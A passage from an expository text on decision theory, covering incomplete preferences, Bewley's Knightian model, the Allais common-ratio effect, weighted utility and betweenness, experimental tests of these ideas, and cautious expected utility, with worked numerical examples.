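So far the contestant has known all the probabilities, and her preferences are incomplete only because her tastes are. Preferences can also be incomplete because beliefs are unsettled, even when tastes are not. Suppose a second contestant assigns $50 a utility of exactly 0.5, and the host offers her either a sure $50 or $100 if it rains tomorrow in a city she knows nothing about. She considers any probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.6 reasonable, so the bet's expected utility can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and she cannot compare it with the $50. She would be indifferent between the $50 and a lottery with a known 50 per cent chance of $100.

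Bewley (2002) developed this model in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which first circulated in 1986. The model is named after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Bewley's agent has one utility function and a set of probability distributions, and prefers one option to another if its expected utility is higher under every distribution. All the distributions give the same probability to events whose chances are objectively known, so the agent compares ordinary lotteries as von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent does.

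An agent who uses a set of probabilities can still have complete preferences. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that she rank options by their lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set. She would then value the rain bet at 0.4 and prefer the $50. Her ranking is complete and reflects an aversion to uncertainty.

Bewley wanted to explain why people who disagree so rarely bet with each other. On the standard theory, if you think rain is 50 per cent likely and I think it is 65 per cent likely, we should both be happy to bet at odds in between. Bewley's agents each consider a range of probabilities, and two of them bet only if their ranges don't overlap. If your range is 40 to 60 per cent and mine is 50 to 80, there is no bet that we would both rather make than not. If mine is 70 to 80, you could sell me a ticket for 65 cents that pays a dollar if it rains, and we would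 both expect to gain.

This explanation also needs what Bewley calls the inertia assumption, that a person keeps the status quo unless she prefers the alternative. Without it, people with incomparable options might decide at random whether to bet. Bewley argues only that inertia is consistent with rationality, and concedes that it does not follow from it. He also accepts that the model often cannot predict which of several incomparable options someone will choose.

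### Incomplete beliefs and tastes together

The obvious way to represent incompleteness in both beliefs and tastes is with a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability distribution and a utility function. The agent prefers one option to another if the first has higher expected utility under every pair. Seidenfeld and colleagues found that such sets behave differently from sets of utility functions alone.

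Suppose Ann thinks rain is 40 per cent likely and values $50 at 0.4, while Bo thinks it is 60 per cent likely and values $50 at 0.6. It seems that someone halfway between them, with a probability of 0.5 and a utility of 0.5, should respect every preference they share. Consider two options:

- X pays $50 if it rains, and otherwise gives a 49 per cent chance of $100.
- Y gives a 51 per cent chance of $100 if it rains, and otherwise pays $50.

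Ann's expected utility is 0.454 for X and 0.444 for Y. Bo's is 0.556 for X and 0.546 for Y. Both prefer X, but the person in between prefers Y, with an expected utility of 0.495 for X and 0.505 for Y. Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that if two people differ in both beliefs and tastes, and there are two prizes that they rank in the same order, the only probability–utility pairs that respect all their shared strict preferences are their own. Any compromise between them therefore violates at least one of those preferences.

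The set of pairs therefore need not be convex, so we cannot fill in the space between two pairs as we did between 0.4 and 0.6. The proof that separates a cone from a point no longer works. Seidenfeld and colleagues instead extend the partial ranking one comparison at a time until it is complete.

Nau makes the set convex again by allowing the utility of a prize to depend on what happens. If we average Ann's and Bo's expected utilities, $50 is worth 0.52 as much as $100 when it rains and 0.48 as much when it doesn't, even though neither cares about the weather for its own sake. The usual axiom against this dependence suffices when preferences are complete, but here it guarantees only that the set contains at least one ordinary pair. Nau needs a stronger axiom to represent preferences by ordinary pairs alone.

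A simpler model represents beliefs by a set of probability distributions and tastes by a separate set of utility functions. The agent prefers one option to another only if it is better under every combination of a distribution and a utility function. Karni and Vierø use this form and credit its axioms to Galaabaatar and Karni's *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (2013). The model reduces to Bewley's when there is only one utility function, and to expected multi-utility when there is only one probability distribution.

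Requiring agreement on every combination of probability and utility can make two options incomparable even when everyone prefers the same one. Suppose one member of a two-person committee thinks rain is 55 per cent likely and values $50 at 0.4, while the other thinks it is 70 per cent likely and values $50 at 0.6. Both prefer $100 if it rains to a sure $50. But the requirement also pairs the first member's probability of 0.55 with the second's utility of 0.6, which favours the $50, so the options become incomparable. That seems wrong for a committee, since no member holds that combination of views. It is more reasonable for a single person whose doubts about the weather are unrelated to her doubts about the value of money.

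*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls the two kinds of incompleteness "indecisiveness in beliefs" and "indecisiveness in tastes". It identifies a limited form of completeness that, together with independence and continuity, covers the agents who are indecisive in at most one of these ways.

Karni and Vierø show how to distinguish incompleteness in beliefs from incompleteness in tastes. To isolate beliefs, we compare a bet on rain with lotteries that have the same prizes and known probabilities. Tastes don't affect this comparison because the prizes are the same, so the agent has no strict preference when the known probability lies between her lowest and highest probabilities of rain. For the second contestant, that range is 40 to 60 per cent whatever the prizes are. To isolate tastes, we compare a lottery that has known probabilities with sure sums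 of money. The second contestant values a 50 per cent chance of $100 at exactly $50. The first has no exact price for it, because $50 and the lottery are incomparable for her.

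## Allais-type choices and weighted utility

Unlike expected multi-utility, which drops completeness and keeps independence, weighted utility ranks every pair of lotteries but weakens independence. It allows a pattern of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953 and that expected utility theory rules out.

### The four gambles

The best-known version of Allais's problem comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In 1979 they asked people to choose between A and B, and between C and D.

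| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning it (otherwise nothing) |
|---|---|---|
| A | $3,000 | 100% |
| B | $4,000 | 80% |
| C | $3,000 | 25% |
| D | $4,000 | 20% |

According to *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 80 per cent of people chose A over B and 65 per cent chose D over C. Economists call this pattern the common-ratio effect, because the chances of winning in C and D are those in A and B divided by four.

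Anyone who prefers A to B and D to C violates independence. C is a 25 per cent chance of playing A and a 75 per cent chance of nothing, and D is the same mixture with B in place of A, so independence requires someone who prefers A to B to find C at least as good as D. The two preferences also imply contradictory utilities. If $0 has utility 0 and $4,000 has utility 1, preferring A to B means that the utility of $3,000 is above 0.8. Preferring D to C means that a quarter of that utility is below 0.2, so the utility itself is below 0.8.

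Allais's own common-consequence version has two choices. The first is between $1 million for sure and a lottery that gives an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. The only difference is that both options in the first choice include an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, which the second choice replaces with an 89 per cent chance of nothing. According to expected utility theory, a shared component cannot affect the choice, but many people choose the sure $1 million in the first and the 10 per cent chance of $5 million in the second.

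### How weighted utility permits A and D

Soo-Hong Chew and K. R. MacCrimmon introduced weighted utility in 1979, and Chew and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1983, according to HET Website's *Alternative Expected Utility*. Each outcome x has a weight w(x) as well as a utility u(x), and the value of a lottery p is

V(p) = Σ p(x)w(x)u(x) / Σ p(x)w(x).

We multiply each probability by the weight of its outcome, rescale the results to add up to 1, and use them in place of the probabilities to average the utilities. If all the weights are equal, they cancel and the formula gives expected utility.

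Suppose that $0, $3,000 and $4,000 have utilities of 0, 0.72 and 1. Suppose also that $0 has a weight of 2 and the other outcomes have a weight of 1, so the probability of getting $0 counts double.

| Gamble | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 / 1 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2) | 0.667 |
| C | 0.25 × 0.72 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 2) | 0.103 |
| D | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 2) | 0.111 |

A is better than B, and D is better than C. The extra weight on $0 lowers the value of B but not of A, which has no chance of paying nothing. C and D will both probably pay nothing, so the extra weight affects them almost equally, and D is better because its prize is larger. With these weights, any utility for $3,000 between 0.667 and 0.778, not just 0.72, leads to A and D. With equal weights, both limits become 0.8, so no utility leads to both choices. If $0 weighs less than the other outcomes, the theory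 permits the reverse pattern, B and C.

In this example, a small change to C, making it a 27 per cent chance of $3,000, is enough to make it better than D and remove the conflict with independence. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, get the same figure from a version of Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory in which people distort the probabilities themselves. People who choose A and D may therefore be close to maximising expected utility, at least for these four gambles.

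### Weak substitution

Under independence, if two lotteries are equally good, either can replace the other in a mixture without changing its value. Weighted utility replaces this with weak substitution, which allows us to adjust the mixing proportion. If p ~ q, then for every share α strictly between 0 and 1 there is a share β such that, for every lottery r,

αp + (1 − α)r ~ βq + (1 − β)r.

Independence would require β to equal α. To find β under weighted utility, let W(p) = Σ p(x)w(x) be the expected weight of a lottery. A has an expected weight of 1, and B has one of 0.8 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Nakamura (2000), in *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles*, gives the value of a mixture as

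V(αp + (1 − α)r) = [αW(p)V(p) + (1 − α)W(r)V(r)] / [αW(p) + (1 − α)W(r)].

This is an average of V(p) and V(r) in which p counts in proportion to αW(p) and r in proportion to (1 − α)W(r). If q is as good as p, putting q in the mixture gives an average of the same two values. The averages are equal when q counts for as much relative to r as p did, so we need βW(q)/(1 − β)W(r) to equal αW(p)/(1 − α)W(r). W(r) cancels, which leaves

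β/(1 − β) = α/(1 − α) × W(p)/W(q).

The odds of getting q equal the odds of getting p multiplied by the ratio of their expected weights. This relation doesn't depend on r, so the same β works for every r.

For example, let S be a sure sum exactly as good as B, with a utility of 0.667 and a weight of 1. D is a 25 per cent chance of B, or odds of 1/3. The formula gives odds of 1/3 × 1.2 = 0.4 for S, or a chance of 2/7 (about 28.6 per cent). That chance of S is worth 0.111, the same as D, whereas a 25 per cent chance of S is worth only 0.095. If the remaining chance yields $4,000 instead of nothing, the mixtures with 25 per cent B and 28.6 per cent S are again equally good, at 0.905.

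### Betweenness and the probability triangle

The formula for mixtures also shows that weighted utility satisfies betweenness, the axiom that a mixture of two lotteries ranks between them. The mixture's value is an average of the two lotteries' values with positive weights, so it must lie between them. A coin toss between A and B is worth 0.691, which is between 0.667 and 0.72. If two lotteries are equally good, any mixture of them is just as good as either.

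If betweenness holds, anyone who shows either the common-ratio effect or the common-consequence effect should also show the other. Let B′ be a 75 per cent chance of A and a 25 per cent chance of B, which gives a 75 per cent chance of $3,000, a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 and a 5 per cent chance of nothing. A choice between A and B′ followed by one between C and D is a common-consequence problem, because replacing the shared 75 per cent chance of $3,000 with nothing turns A into C and B′ into D. By betweenness, anyone who prefers A to B also prefers A to B′.

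We can picture the theory by plotting every lottery over these three prizes in a triangle, with the chance of $0 on the horizontal axis and the chance of $4,000 on the vertical axis. A is at (0, 0), B at (0.2, 0.8), C at (0.75, 0) and D at (0.8, 0.2). The lines from A to B and from C to D both have slope 4.

Under expected utility, lotteries of equal value lie on parallel straight lines. If B is below the line through A, then D is also below the line through C, and the agent must choose A and C. Under weighted utility the lines are still straight but no longer parallel. If a is the chance of $0 and b is the chance of $4,000, the lotteries with value v satisfy

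0.72 − 0.72a + 0.28b = v(1 + a).

The slope of this line is (v + 0.72)/0.28, so lines of higher value are steeper. The line through A has a slope of about 5.1, so B lies below it. The line through C has a slope of about 2.9, so D lies above it.

All these lines pass through the point where a = −1 and b is about −5.1, because both sides of the equation are zero there for every v. Lines of equal value that crossed inside the triangle would violate transitivity, but this point is outside it because a lottery can't have negative probabilities.

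Weighted utility allows almost no incomparability. Nakamura counts two lotteries as indifferent whenever neither is preferred, which would include incomparable ones. He assumes continuity, a form of betweenness and no cycles of strict preference. A pay rise in law did not settle the would-be musician's choice between law and music. Nakamura's assumptions then imply that she has no preference between music and any lottery. Theories that allow both Allais-type choices and incomparable options therefore use a set of weight functions, or a set of utility functions, instead of a single one.

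### Whether betweenness is a requirement of rationality

Early defenders of expected utility, including Leonard Savage, held that the theory describes how people should choose. They also held that people who chose A and D would change their minds once someone pointed out the contradiction. According to the HET Website, later experiments designed with this reply in mind still cast doubt on it.

*Rational risk‐aversion* (Williamson and Bottomley, 2024) argues that expected utility theory is too strict even as a standard for rational choice, because it forbids reasonable preferences. Lara Buchak proposed a more permissive theory, risk-weighted expected utility, in 2013. In her theory, an agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. The result is expected utility if r(p) = p, while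 an r(p) that stays below p makes the agent cautious.

The four gambles cannot always distinguish Buchak's theory from weighted utility. If r(p) = p/(2 − p), her theory gives A, B, C and D the same values as in the table above. The two theories still differ on mixtures. A coin toss between B and the equally good sum S gives a 50 per cent chance of S, a 40 per cent chance of $4,000 and a 10 per cent chance of nothing. Its value under weighted utility is 0.667, the same as that of B and S. Under Buchak's theory its value is r(0.9) × 0.667 + r(0.4) × 0.333 = 0.629, so an agent who follows her theory would pay to avoid a coin toss between two options that the agent finds equally good. Williamson and Bottomley think that this is irrational and that philosophers have overlooked betweenness.

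A defender of Buchak can reply that the coin toss changes the overall spread of outcomes. Unlike S, the coin toss might pay nothing, so someone who cares about the whole spread may reasonably judge it separately from S and B. This reply explains why the coin toss might be worse than S, but it explains less convincingly why the coin toss is worse than B, which is twice as likely to pay nothing.

Betweenness is also awkward to defend without independence. It seems plausible because the coin can only give the agent something as good as what she would otherwise have had. But similar reasoning supports independence. C and D each give a 75 per cent chance of nothing, and otherwise C leads to A and D leads to B. If she prefers A to B, it is hard to see how D could be better than C. Anyone who defends weighted utility has to accept this kind of reasoning for betweenness and reject it for independence.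 The obvious justification is that betweenness rules out fewer preferences that seem reasonable, but that will not satisfy a committed expected utility theorist.

Williamson and Bottomley also object that expected utility and Buchak's theory both require risk to matter in the same way whether someone is gambling for loose change or for millions. Buchak's r depends only on probabilities. Under weighted utility the weights belong to outcomes, so a person can give ruin a large weight while treating small losses almost as expected utility would. But weights must not fall too quickly as outcomes improve. If we lower the weight of $4,000 to 0.5 in the example, a 25 per cent chance of $4,000 is worth less (0.077) than a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 (0.103), which is absurd.

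Another objection applies to every theory that permits aversion to risk itself. *Can Risk Aversion Survive the Long Run?* (Wilkinson 2022) describes arguments that start from the fact that each decision is one of a very long series. Someone who took B a thousand times would expect to win $3.2 million, and would have less than a one in ten thousand chance of winning less than the $3 million she would get from taking A every time. If she considers the whole series, she should take B even under a cautious theory. Theories that permit risk aversion would then have the same implications as risk-neutral ones in nearly all practical cases, so we might as well use the simpler, risk-neutral theory. This argument is weaker for a one-off choice with stakes too large for later gambles to offset.

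### How noise can imitate the effect

Experimenters usually ask each person each question once, but people do not always answer the same question the same way. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024) repeated each choice eleven times with 115 students in *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences*, and every student was inconsistent at least once.

Random errors can make someone who maximises expected utility look like an Allais chooser. Suppose her utility for $3,000 is 0.9, so A is better than B by 0.1 and C is better than D by a quarter of that, 0.025. Each time she compares two gambles, she misjudges the difference by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. She will choose A 84 per cent of the time but C only 60 per cent, because dividing the probabilities by four shrinks the difference between the gambles but not her errors.

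Her errors alone would not make her choose D more often than C, but a group of people with different preferences can choose D more often. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2022, online appendix) imagine a group in which two-thirds prefer A and C and one-third prefer B and D. The majority always choose A but pick at random between C and D, while the others make no mistakes. In this group, 67 per cent choose A and 67 per cent choose D, although nobody has the preferences that Allais described.

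The appendix also shows that, under this explanation, the share choosing C must be at least half the share choosing A if everyone makes at least as many errors between C and D as between A and B. Kahneman and Tversky's figures were 35 per cent for C and 80 per cent for A. This is just outside the limit, but the gap is small enough that chance could explain it in a small sample. Without the restriction on errors, noise could explain those figures too.

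### Asking for valuations instead

In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argue that we can therefore learn little from choices alone about whether people really have a common-ratio preference. They ask people for valuations instead. For the four gambles, they would ask what sure sum is as good as B, and what prize is as good as D if the chance of winning it is 25 per cent. Someone who maximises expected utility gives the same answer to both, a sum with a utility of 0.8. In the weighted utility example, the answers would have utilities of 0.667 and 0.778, so the second sum would be larger. If errors are as likely to raise an answer as to lower it by the same amount, they cancel out on average.

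They asked 900 people online for paired valuations of this kind and found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference. They also gave the same people paired choices, and showed that noise could produce the common-ratio effect in people who lacked the preference.

The few earlier studies that used valuations had mixed results. In one that McGranaghan and colleagues describe, people said on average that an 80 per cent chance of $5.80 was as good as a sure $4, but that a 20 per cent chance of $5.27 was as good as a 25 per cent chance of $4. The average prize needed to match the $4 option therefore fell, as Allais would predict. In another study, which used a 40 per cent chance and then a 10 per cent one, the average prize rose from $9.77 to $10.22.

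Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, asked 252 people to value the same lotteries in four ways, including as sums of money and as chances of winning $30. Each method produced a different majority ranking, so errors in valuations do not simply cancel out. However, their model implies that differences between valuations are still informative if the comparisons are equally difficult, and they conclude that the paired valuations of McGranaghan and colleagues meet this condition.

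### Counting majorities

Echenique and Tserenjigmid defend the traditional method of asking people to choose. They first question the assumption that a person adds a separate random error to the value of each lottery. Such errors violate independence by themselves, so it is odd to treat someone who makes them as an expected utility maximiser. In an alternative model by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, a person's utility function varies from one occasion to the next, but she always maximises expected utility under her current one. Dividing all the probabilities by four then never changes which gamble has the higher expected utility, so she chooses A exactly as often as C. If people vary in this way, any reliable difference between the percentages choosing A and C is evidence against expected utility.

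Echenique and Tserenjigmid also propose a stricter test that works under both models. It counts a common-ratio effect only when a majority chooses A and a majority chooses D. The person in the example above, who chose A 84 per cent of the time and C 60 per cent of the time, would not pass. Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the test to 143 experimental designs from an earlier survey, with 14,909 participants. On average, 67 per cent of participants chose A and 48 per cent chose C. A was more popular than C in 79 per cent of the designs, but only 41 per cent of the designs passed the test. Another 7 per cent showed the reverse effect, with majorities for B and C.

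When they applied the same test to the choices that McGranaghan and colleagues had collected, they found the effect in 10 per cent of cases and the reverse effect in another 10 per cent. They attribute the low rate partly to the choice of prizes and probabilities. They simulated a person who follows prospect theory and tested 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. The simulated person made Allais-type choices in only 383 of them, all with a sure sum within 20 per cent of the gamble's expected value. Experimenters who ignore this when choosing the numbers will usually miss the effect even if it exists. But the simulated person never showed the reverse effect, so the choice of numbers does not explain why the reverse effect was just as common in the real data.

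They have a good reason not to accept every result that noise could explain. They simulated 10,000 experiments in which the choices followed prospect theory with errors. The majority test rejected expected utility in 9,727 of them, compared with only 3 for a test that accepts any percentages that a mixed group of error-prone expected utility maximisers could produce.

They also criticise valuations, because the average answer is biased unless utility is linear in money. This does not explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found no common-ratio preference. Their appendix shows that the bias makes such a preference more likely to appear if each extra dollar is worth less than the last and the errors are independent and alike. Other kinds of error could hide the preference.

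A more serious weakness of the majority test is that it assumes the group shares a common preference. The imaginary group of two-thirds and one-third would pass the test even though no one in it violates expected utility. Group percentages cannot rule this out, so we need evidence about individuals.

### Repeated choices by the same person

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues provide such evidence by using response times. People usually answer faster when they prefer one option strongly, so the times help to separate a preference from a run of errors. For each person and each pair of options, the researchers counted only the answers given within a certain time and checked whether she chose one option at least as often as the other, whatever the cutoff. If she did, and if her errors average out to zero, that option has the higher utility in every model, within a broad class, that fits her choices and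 times. The researchers could reach a conclusion with this method in 89 per cent of cases.

In one of the three common-ratio problems, participants could take 16 Swiss francs for sure or an 80 per cent chance of 21. The scaled-down version offered a 25 per cent chance of 16 francs or a 20 per cent chance of 21. Across the three problems, between 9 and 14 per cent of those with a clear preference preferred the riskier gamble when the alternative was certain, compared with between 52 and 65 per cent in the scaled-down versions. The researchers also found the common-consequence effect in two problems out of three.

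This result cannot come from pooling people with different preferences, because the method establishes each person's preferences separately. The result is the best evidence that the common-ratio effect is real. But the participants were students at one university, and the experiment used only a few combinations of prizes and probabilities, so it does not show how widespread the effect is.

### Where the effect appears, and a problem for betweenness

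In a newer experiment, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) varied the probabilities much more widely. They collected valuations from 2,102 people for 20 combinations of the chance of winning in B and the ratio that turns A and B into C and D. This time they did find a common-ratio preference on average, which grew as the ratio fell and disappeared at the two largest ratios they tried. Kahneman and Tversky's ratio of 0.25 is fairly small, and about a third of the 143 earlier designs used exactly their probabilities. Both sides of the dispute now find the effect under some conditions but not others, so they are closer than they first appear.

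The same experiment is evidence against weighted utility as a description of how people choose. Each person valued gambles like A, B, C and D and also a mixture like B′, so the researchers could measure the common-ratio and common-consequence effects together. Betweenness implies that the two effects should match. At probabilities close to the traditional ones, people showed both effects. Over much of the range, though, they showed a modest common-ratio effect and a strong reverse common-consequence effect. They also tended to like B′ more than betweenness allows, as if they wanted only part of the gamble.

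Earlier tests also found frequent violations of betweenness, but some found that people like mixtures and others that they dislike them. Williamson and Bottomley defend betweenness as a norm of rational choice, and these findings don't refute that. But the findings do mean that we cannot explain most people's Allais-type choices with weights like those in the example. McGranaghan and colleagues propose a different model, in which people trade off the total chance of winning something against how much they expect to win. They built it to explain a common-ratio preference combined with a reverse common-consequence preference and a liking for mixtures, but only 15 per cent of individual observations fit this pattern.

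## Allais-type choices when the ranking is incomplete

A few theories drop completeness, as expected multi-utility does, and also weaken independence, as weighted utility does. Under some of them, an agent can choose A over B and D over C without preferring A to B. *Incomplete Variational Preferences* (Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin, 2017) lists only five works of this kind.

Someone who gives up completeness has a reason to doubt independence too. As Chambers and colleagues point out, the standard arguments for independence require an agent to rank options that she isn't choosing between. In the common-ratio problem, C amounts to a 25 per cent chance of getting A and D to a 25 per cent chance of getting B, so it seems that she should compare C with D by first comparing A with B, provided she can. If she can't, she may still have a clear view about C and D, since the chances of winning are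 similar and D has the larger prize. Transitivity doesn't face this difficulty, because it doesn't require her to rank the hard pairs from which a doubtful chain might start.

### Agreement among utility–weight pairs

Karni and Zhou (2021), in *Weighted utility theory with incomplete preferences*, give the agent a set of pairs, each consisting of a utility function u and a weight function w. She strictly prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when

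V(p) > V(q) for every pair (u, w) in the set,

where V is the value that weighted utility assigns under that pair. If the set contains one pair, this is ordinary weighted utility. If every outcome has the same weight in every pair, it is a form of expected multi-utility.

A is $3,000 for sure, B is an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, C is a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 and D is a 20 per cent chance of $4,000. Suppose that $0, $3,000 and $4,000 have utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1, and that the two larger prizes each have a weight of 1. The agent's set contains two weights for $0, one of 1 and one of 2.

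| Gamble | Value if $0 has a weight of 1 | Value if $0 has a weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.667 |
| C | 0.1875 | 0.1875 / 1.75 = 0.107 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 / 1.8 = 0.111 |

D is better than C under both weights, so she prefers D. With these utilities, D is better than C under any positive weight for $0. But B is better than A under the first weight and worse under the second, so A and B are incomparable. If the chance of winning in B rises slightly, to 85 per cent, B is worth 0.85 or 0.739, and she still doesn't prefer it to A.

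Suppose an experimenter makes her choose one gamble from each pair. She takes D, but has to pick arbitrarily between A and B. If she picks A, her answers match those of someone who prefers A to B, and the experimenter will count her as an Allais chooser. She could just as easily have picked B, which would have made her answers consistent with expected utility theory.

She does violate independence, because she prefers D to C but has no preference between A and B. Independence requires anyone who prefers D to C to prefer B to A as well. This is not the violation her answers suggest, and an experimenter could detect it only by letting her decline to rank A and B.

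### The four axioms

Karni and Zhou derive their representation for lotteries over a finite set of at least three outcomes. They start from strict preference and assume four axioms:

- **Strict partial order.** Strict preference is transitive, and the agent never prefers a lottery to itself.
- **Archimedean.** If p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of p and r is worse than q.
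- **Betweenness.** If p ≻ q, then any mixture of the two is worse than p and better than q.
- **Partial substitution.** This is an analogue of weak substitution, the axiom that lets equally good lotteries replace each other once we adjust the mixing proportion.

Weak substitution would constrain the agent in the example very little, because it applies only when she is indifferent between two lotteries. She is never indifferent between two different lotteries over her three prizes. Two lotteries that are equally good under the first weight have the same expected utility. If they are also equally good under the second, they have the same chance of $0 too, which makes them the same lottery.

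A further problem is that the adjusted proportion depends on the weight of $0. If the weight is 2, a 28.6 per cent chance of a sure sum as good as B can replace a 25 per cent chance of B, but if the weight is 1, the proportion stays at 25 per cent. No single proportion works for an agent with both weights, so an axiom for incomplete preferences cannot rely on one.

Incomplete preferences can also violate the Archimedean axiom. The game-show contestant, whose two functions give $50 a utility of 0.4 and 0.6, strictly prefers a sure $50 to a 40 per cent chance of $100. She also prefers $100 to $50, so the axiom requires some mixture of $100 and the 40 per cent lottery to be worse than $50. But every such mixture gives more than a 40 per cent chance of $100, so it is better than $50 under the 0.4 function. Karni and Zhou avoid the problem by requiring a strictly higher value under every pair.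 The contestant then has no preference between the sure $50 and the 40 per cent lottery, because they tie under the 0.4 function.

A theorist who starts from weak preference cannot keep both common continuity axioms and incompleteness, even by weakening independence as far as betweenness. One of these axioms, mixture continuity, requires a weak preference that holds along a sequence of mixtures to hold at the limit too. Juan Dubra proved in 2011 that, given independence, a non-trivial weak preference relation that satisfies both axioms must be complete. Karni and Safra's *Continuity, completeness, betweenness and cone-monotonicity* (2015) shows that the same is true if betweenness replaces independence.

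### Incomplete tastes and incomplete perception

Karni and Zhou also axiomatise two special cases, which Chambers and colleagues describe as incompleteness of tastes and incompleteness of perception. When tastes are incomplete, all the pairs share a weight function and only the utilities differ, so the agent has no settled view of how good $3,000 is compared with $4,000. When perception is incomplete, as in the example above, the pairs share a utility function and only the weights differ. The agent is then settled about that comparison, but not about how much a chance of winning nothing should count.

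The word "perception" fits only loosely, because the weights attach to outcomes rather than probabilities. A large weight on $0 could equally reflect a dread of winning nothing, which seems more like a taste than a perception.

The two cases differ in what they imply about sure outcomes. If an outcome x is certain, its weight cancels, because w(x)u(x)/w(x) = u(x). Someone with several weight functions but only one utility function can therefore rank every pair of sure outcomes. The would-be musician can't compare law and music even when she is certain of succeeding in either, so representing her preferences requires several utility functions. If someone can rank all the sure outcomes but not all the lotteries, she might have several weight functions, several utility functions, or both.

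Other theories also weaken independence. *Yaari's dual theory without the completeness axiom* (Maccheroni, 2004) uses a set of functions that transform probabilities. One lottery is better than another when its average payout, calculated with the transformed probabilities, is higher under every function. An unpublished 2014 paper by Zvi Safra, described by Chambers and colleagues, keeps betweenness. It represents an incomplete ranking with several functions that each satisfy betweenness, and one lottery ranks above another when all the functions agree.

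### Why A and D, and not B and C

Whether the agent's utilities or her weights are unsettled makes a large difference to the common-ratio problem. Each agent in the next table has two utility–weight pairs, and the two larger prizes always have a weight of 1.

| Agent | Utility of $3,000 | Weight of $0 | A or B | C or D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.75 or 0.85 | 1 | incomparable | incomparable |
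| Jonas | 0.75 | 1 or 2 | incomparable | prefers D |
| Kira | 0.70 or 0.76 | 2 | prefers A | prefers D |
| Leo | 0.85 | 0.5 or 1 | incomparable | prefers C |

Ines has ordinary expected multi-utility preferences. Depending on the utility function, A is worth 0.75 or 0.85 to her, against 0.8 for B, so the two are incomparable. C and D are A and B with the chances divided by four. C is worth 0.1875 or 0.2125, against 0.2 for D, so this pair is incomparable too, as independence requires. If she has to choose, she may pick either option from each pair. She may therefore pick A and D, which looks like a violation of independence even though her preferences satisfy it.

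Kira has a real Allais preference even though her ranking is incomplete. A is better than B and D is better than C under both of her utility functions. But she can't compare A with an 85 per cent chance of $4,000, because that chance has a utility of 0.739 for her, which lies between her two utilities for $3,000.

If Ines tossed a coin for each choice, she would pick the pair A and D a quarter of the time, and the pair B and C equally often. If she instead followed one of her two utility functions, chosen at random on each occasion, she would choose A exactly as often as C, as in the model of a fluctuating utility function that Echenique and Tserenjigmid discuss. Neither method produces the lopsided results of real experiments. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) reports that more than half of the 95 people Kahneman and Tversky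 asked chose A and D.

Jonas's arbitrary picks favour the usual pattern, since he may choose A but never chooses C, but only because we assumed that $0 might count for more than the other prizes and never for less. For Leo, $0 might count for less but never for more. He prefers C to D, and if he happens to pick B over A, he shows the reverse of the Allais pattern. His preferences fit Karni and Zhou's representation as well as Jonas's do.

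Incompleteness therefore permits the choice of A and D, but it does not explain why people choose that pair so much more often than B and C. To explain that, we need to know how people choose between options they can't compare.

### Cautious expected utility

People may take the sure thing when in doubt. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues build a theory of risky choice around this idea. The agent has a set of utility functions for money. Each function gives a lottery a certainty equivalent, the sure sum that is as good as the lottery under that function. She values the lottery at the lowest of these sums.

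For example, someone might think an even chance of $10,000 or nothing could be worth anything from $3,500 to $4,500 to her. Under this rule she would pay at most $3,500 for it.

Suppose that Ines follows the rule and that her first utility function is linear, so $3,000 has three-quarters of the utility of $4,000. Her second function consists of straight lines joining four points: $0 has a utility of 0, $800 has 0.15, $3,000 has 0.85 and $4,000 has 1.

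Under the second function, B has an expected utility of 0.8. This lies on the line between $800 and $3,000, so the certainty equivalent of B is

800 + (0.8 − 0.15)/(0.85 − 0.15) × 2,200 ≈ $2,843.

We can find the others in the same way.

| Gamble | Certainty equivalent, linear function | Certainty equivalent, second function | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| B | $3,200 | $2,843 | $2,843 |
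| C | $750 | $996 | $750 |
| D | $800 | $957 | $800 |

She now chooses A and D. Neither function alone would lead to this pair, since she would choose B and D under the linear function and A and C under the second. Caution lowers the value of B but not that of A, because $3,000 for sure is worth $3,000 under any function. The linear function gives the lower value for both C and D, so she compares them by that function and chooses D.

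The rule gives a sure sum an advantage because it compares sums of money rather than utilities. In an earlier model by Maccheroni, the agent values a lottery at its lowest expected utility. A sure sum then also has several possible values, so it loses its advantage. Ines would value A at 0.75 and B at 0.8, and would therefore choose B.

### Two ways to derive the rule

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues first derive the rule for an agent whose preferences are complete. In place of independence they assume an axiom called negative certainty independence, which David Dillenberger proposed in 2010. It applies when a lottery p is at least as good as a sure sum x. For any lottery q and any share λ, the axiom then requires that

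λp + (1 − λ)q ≽ λx + (1 − λ)q.

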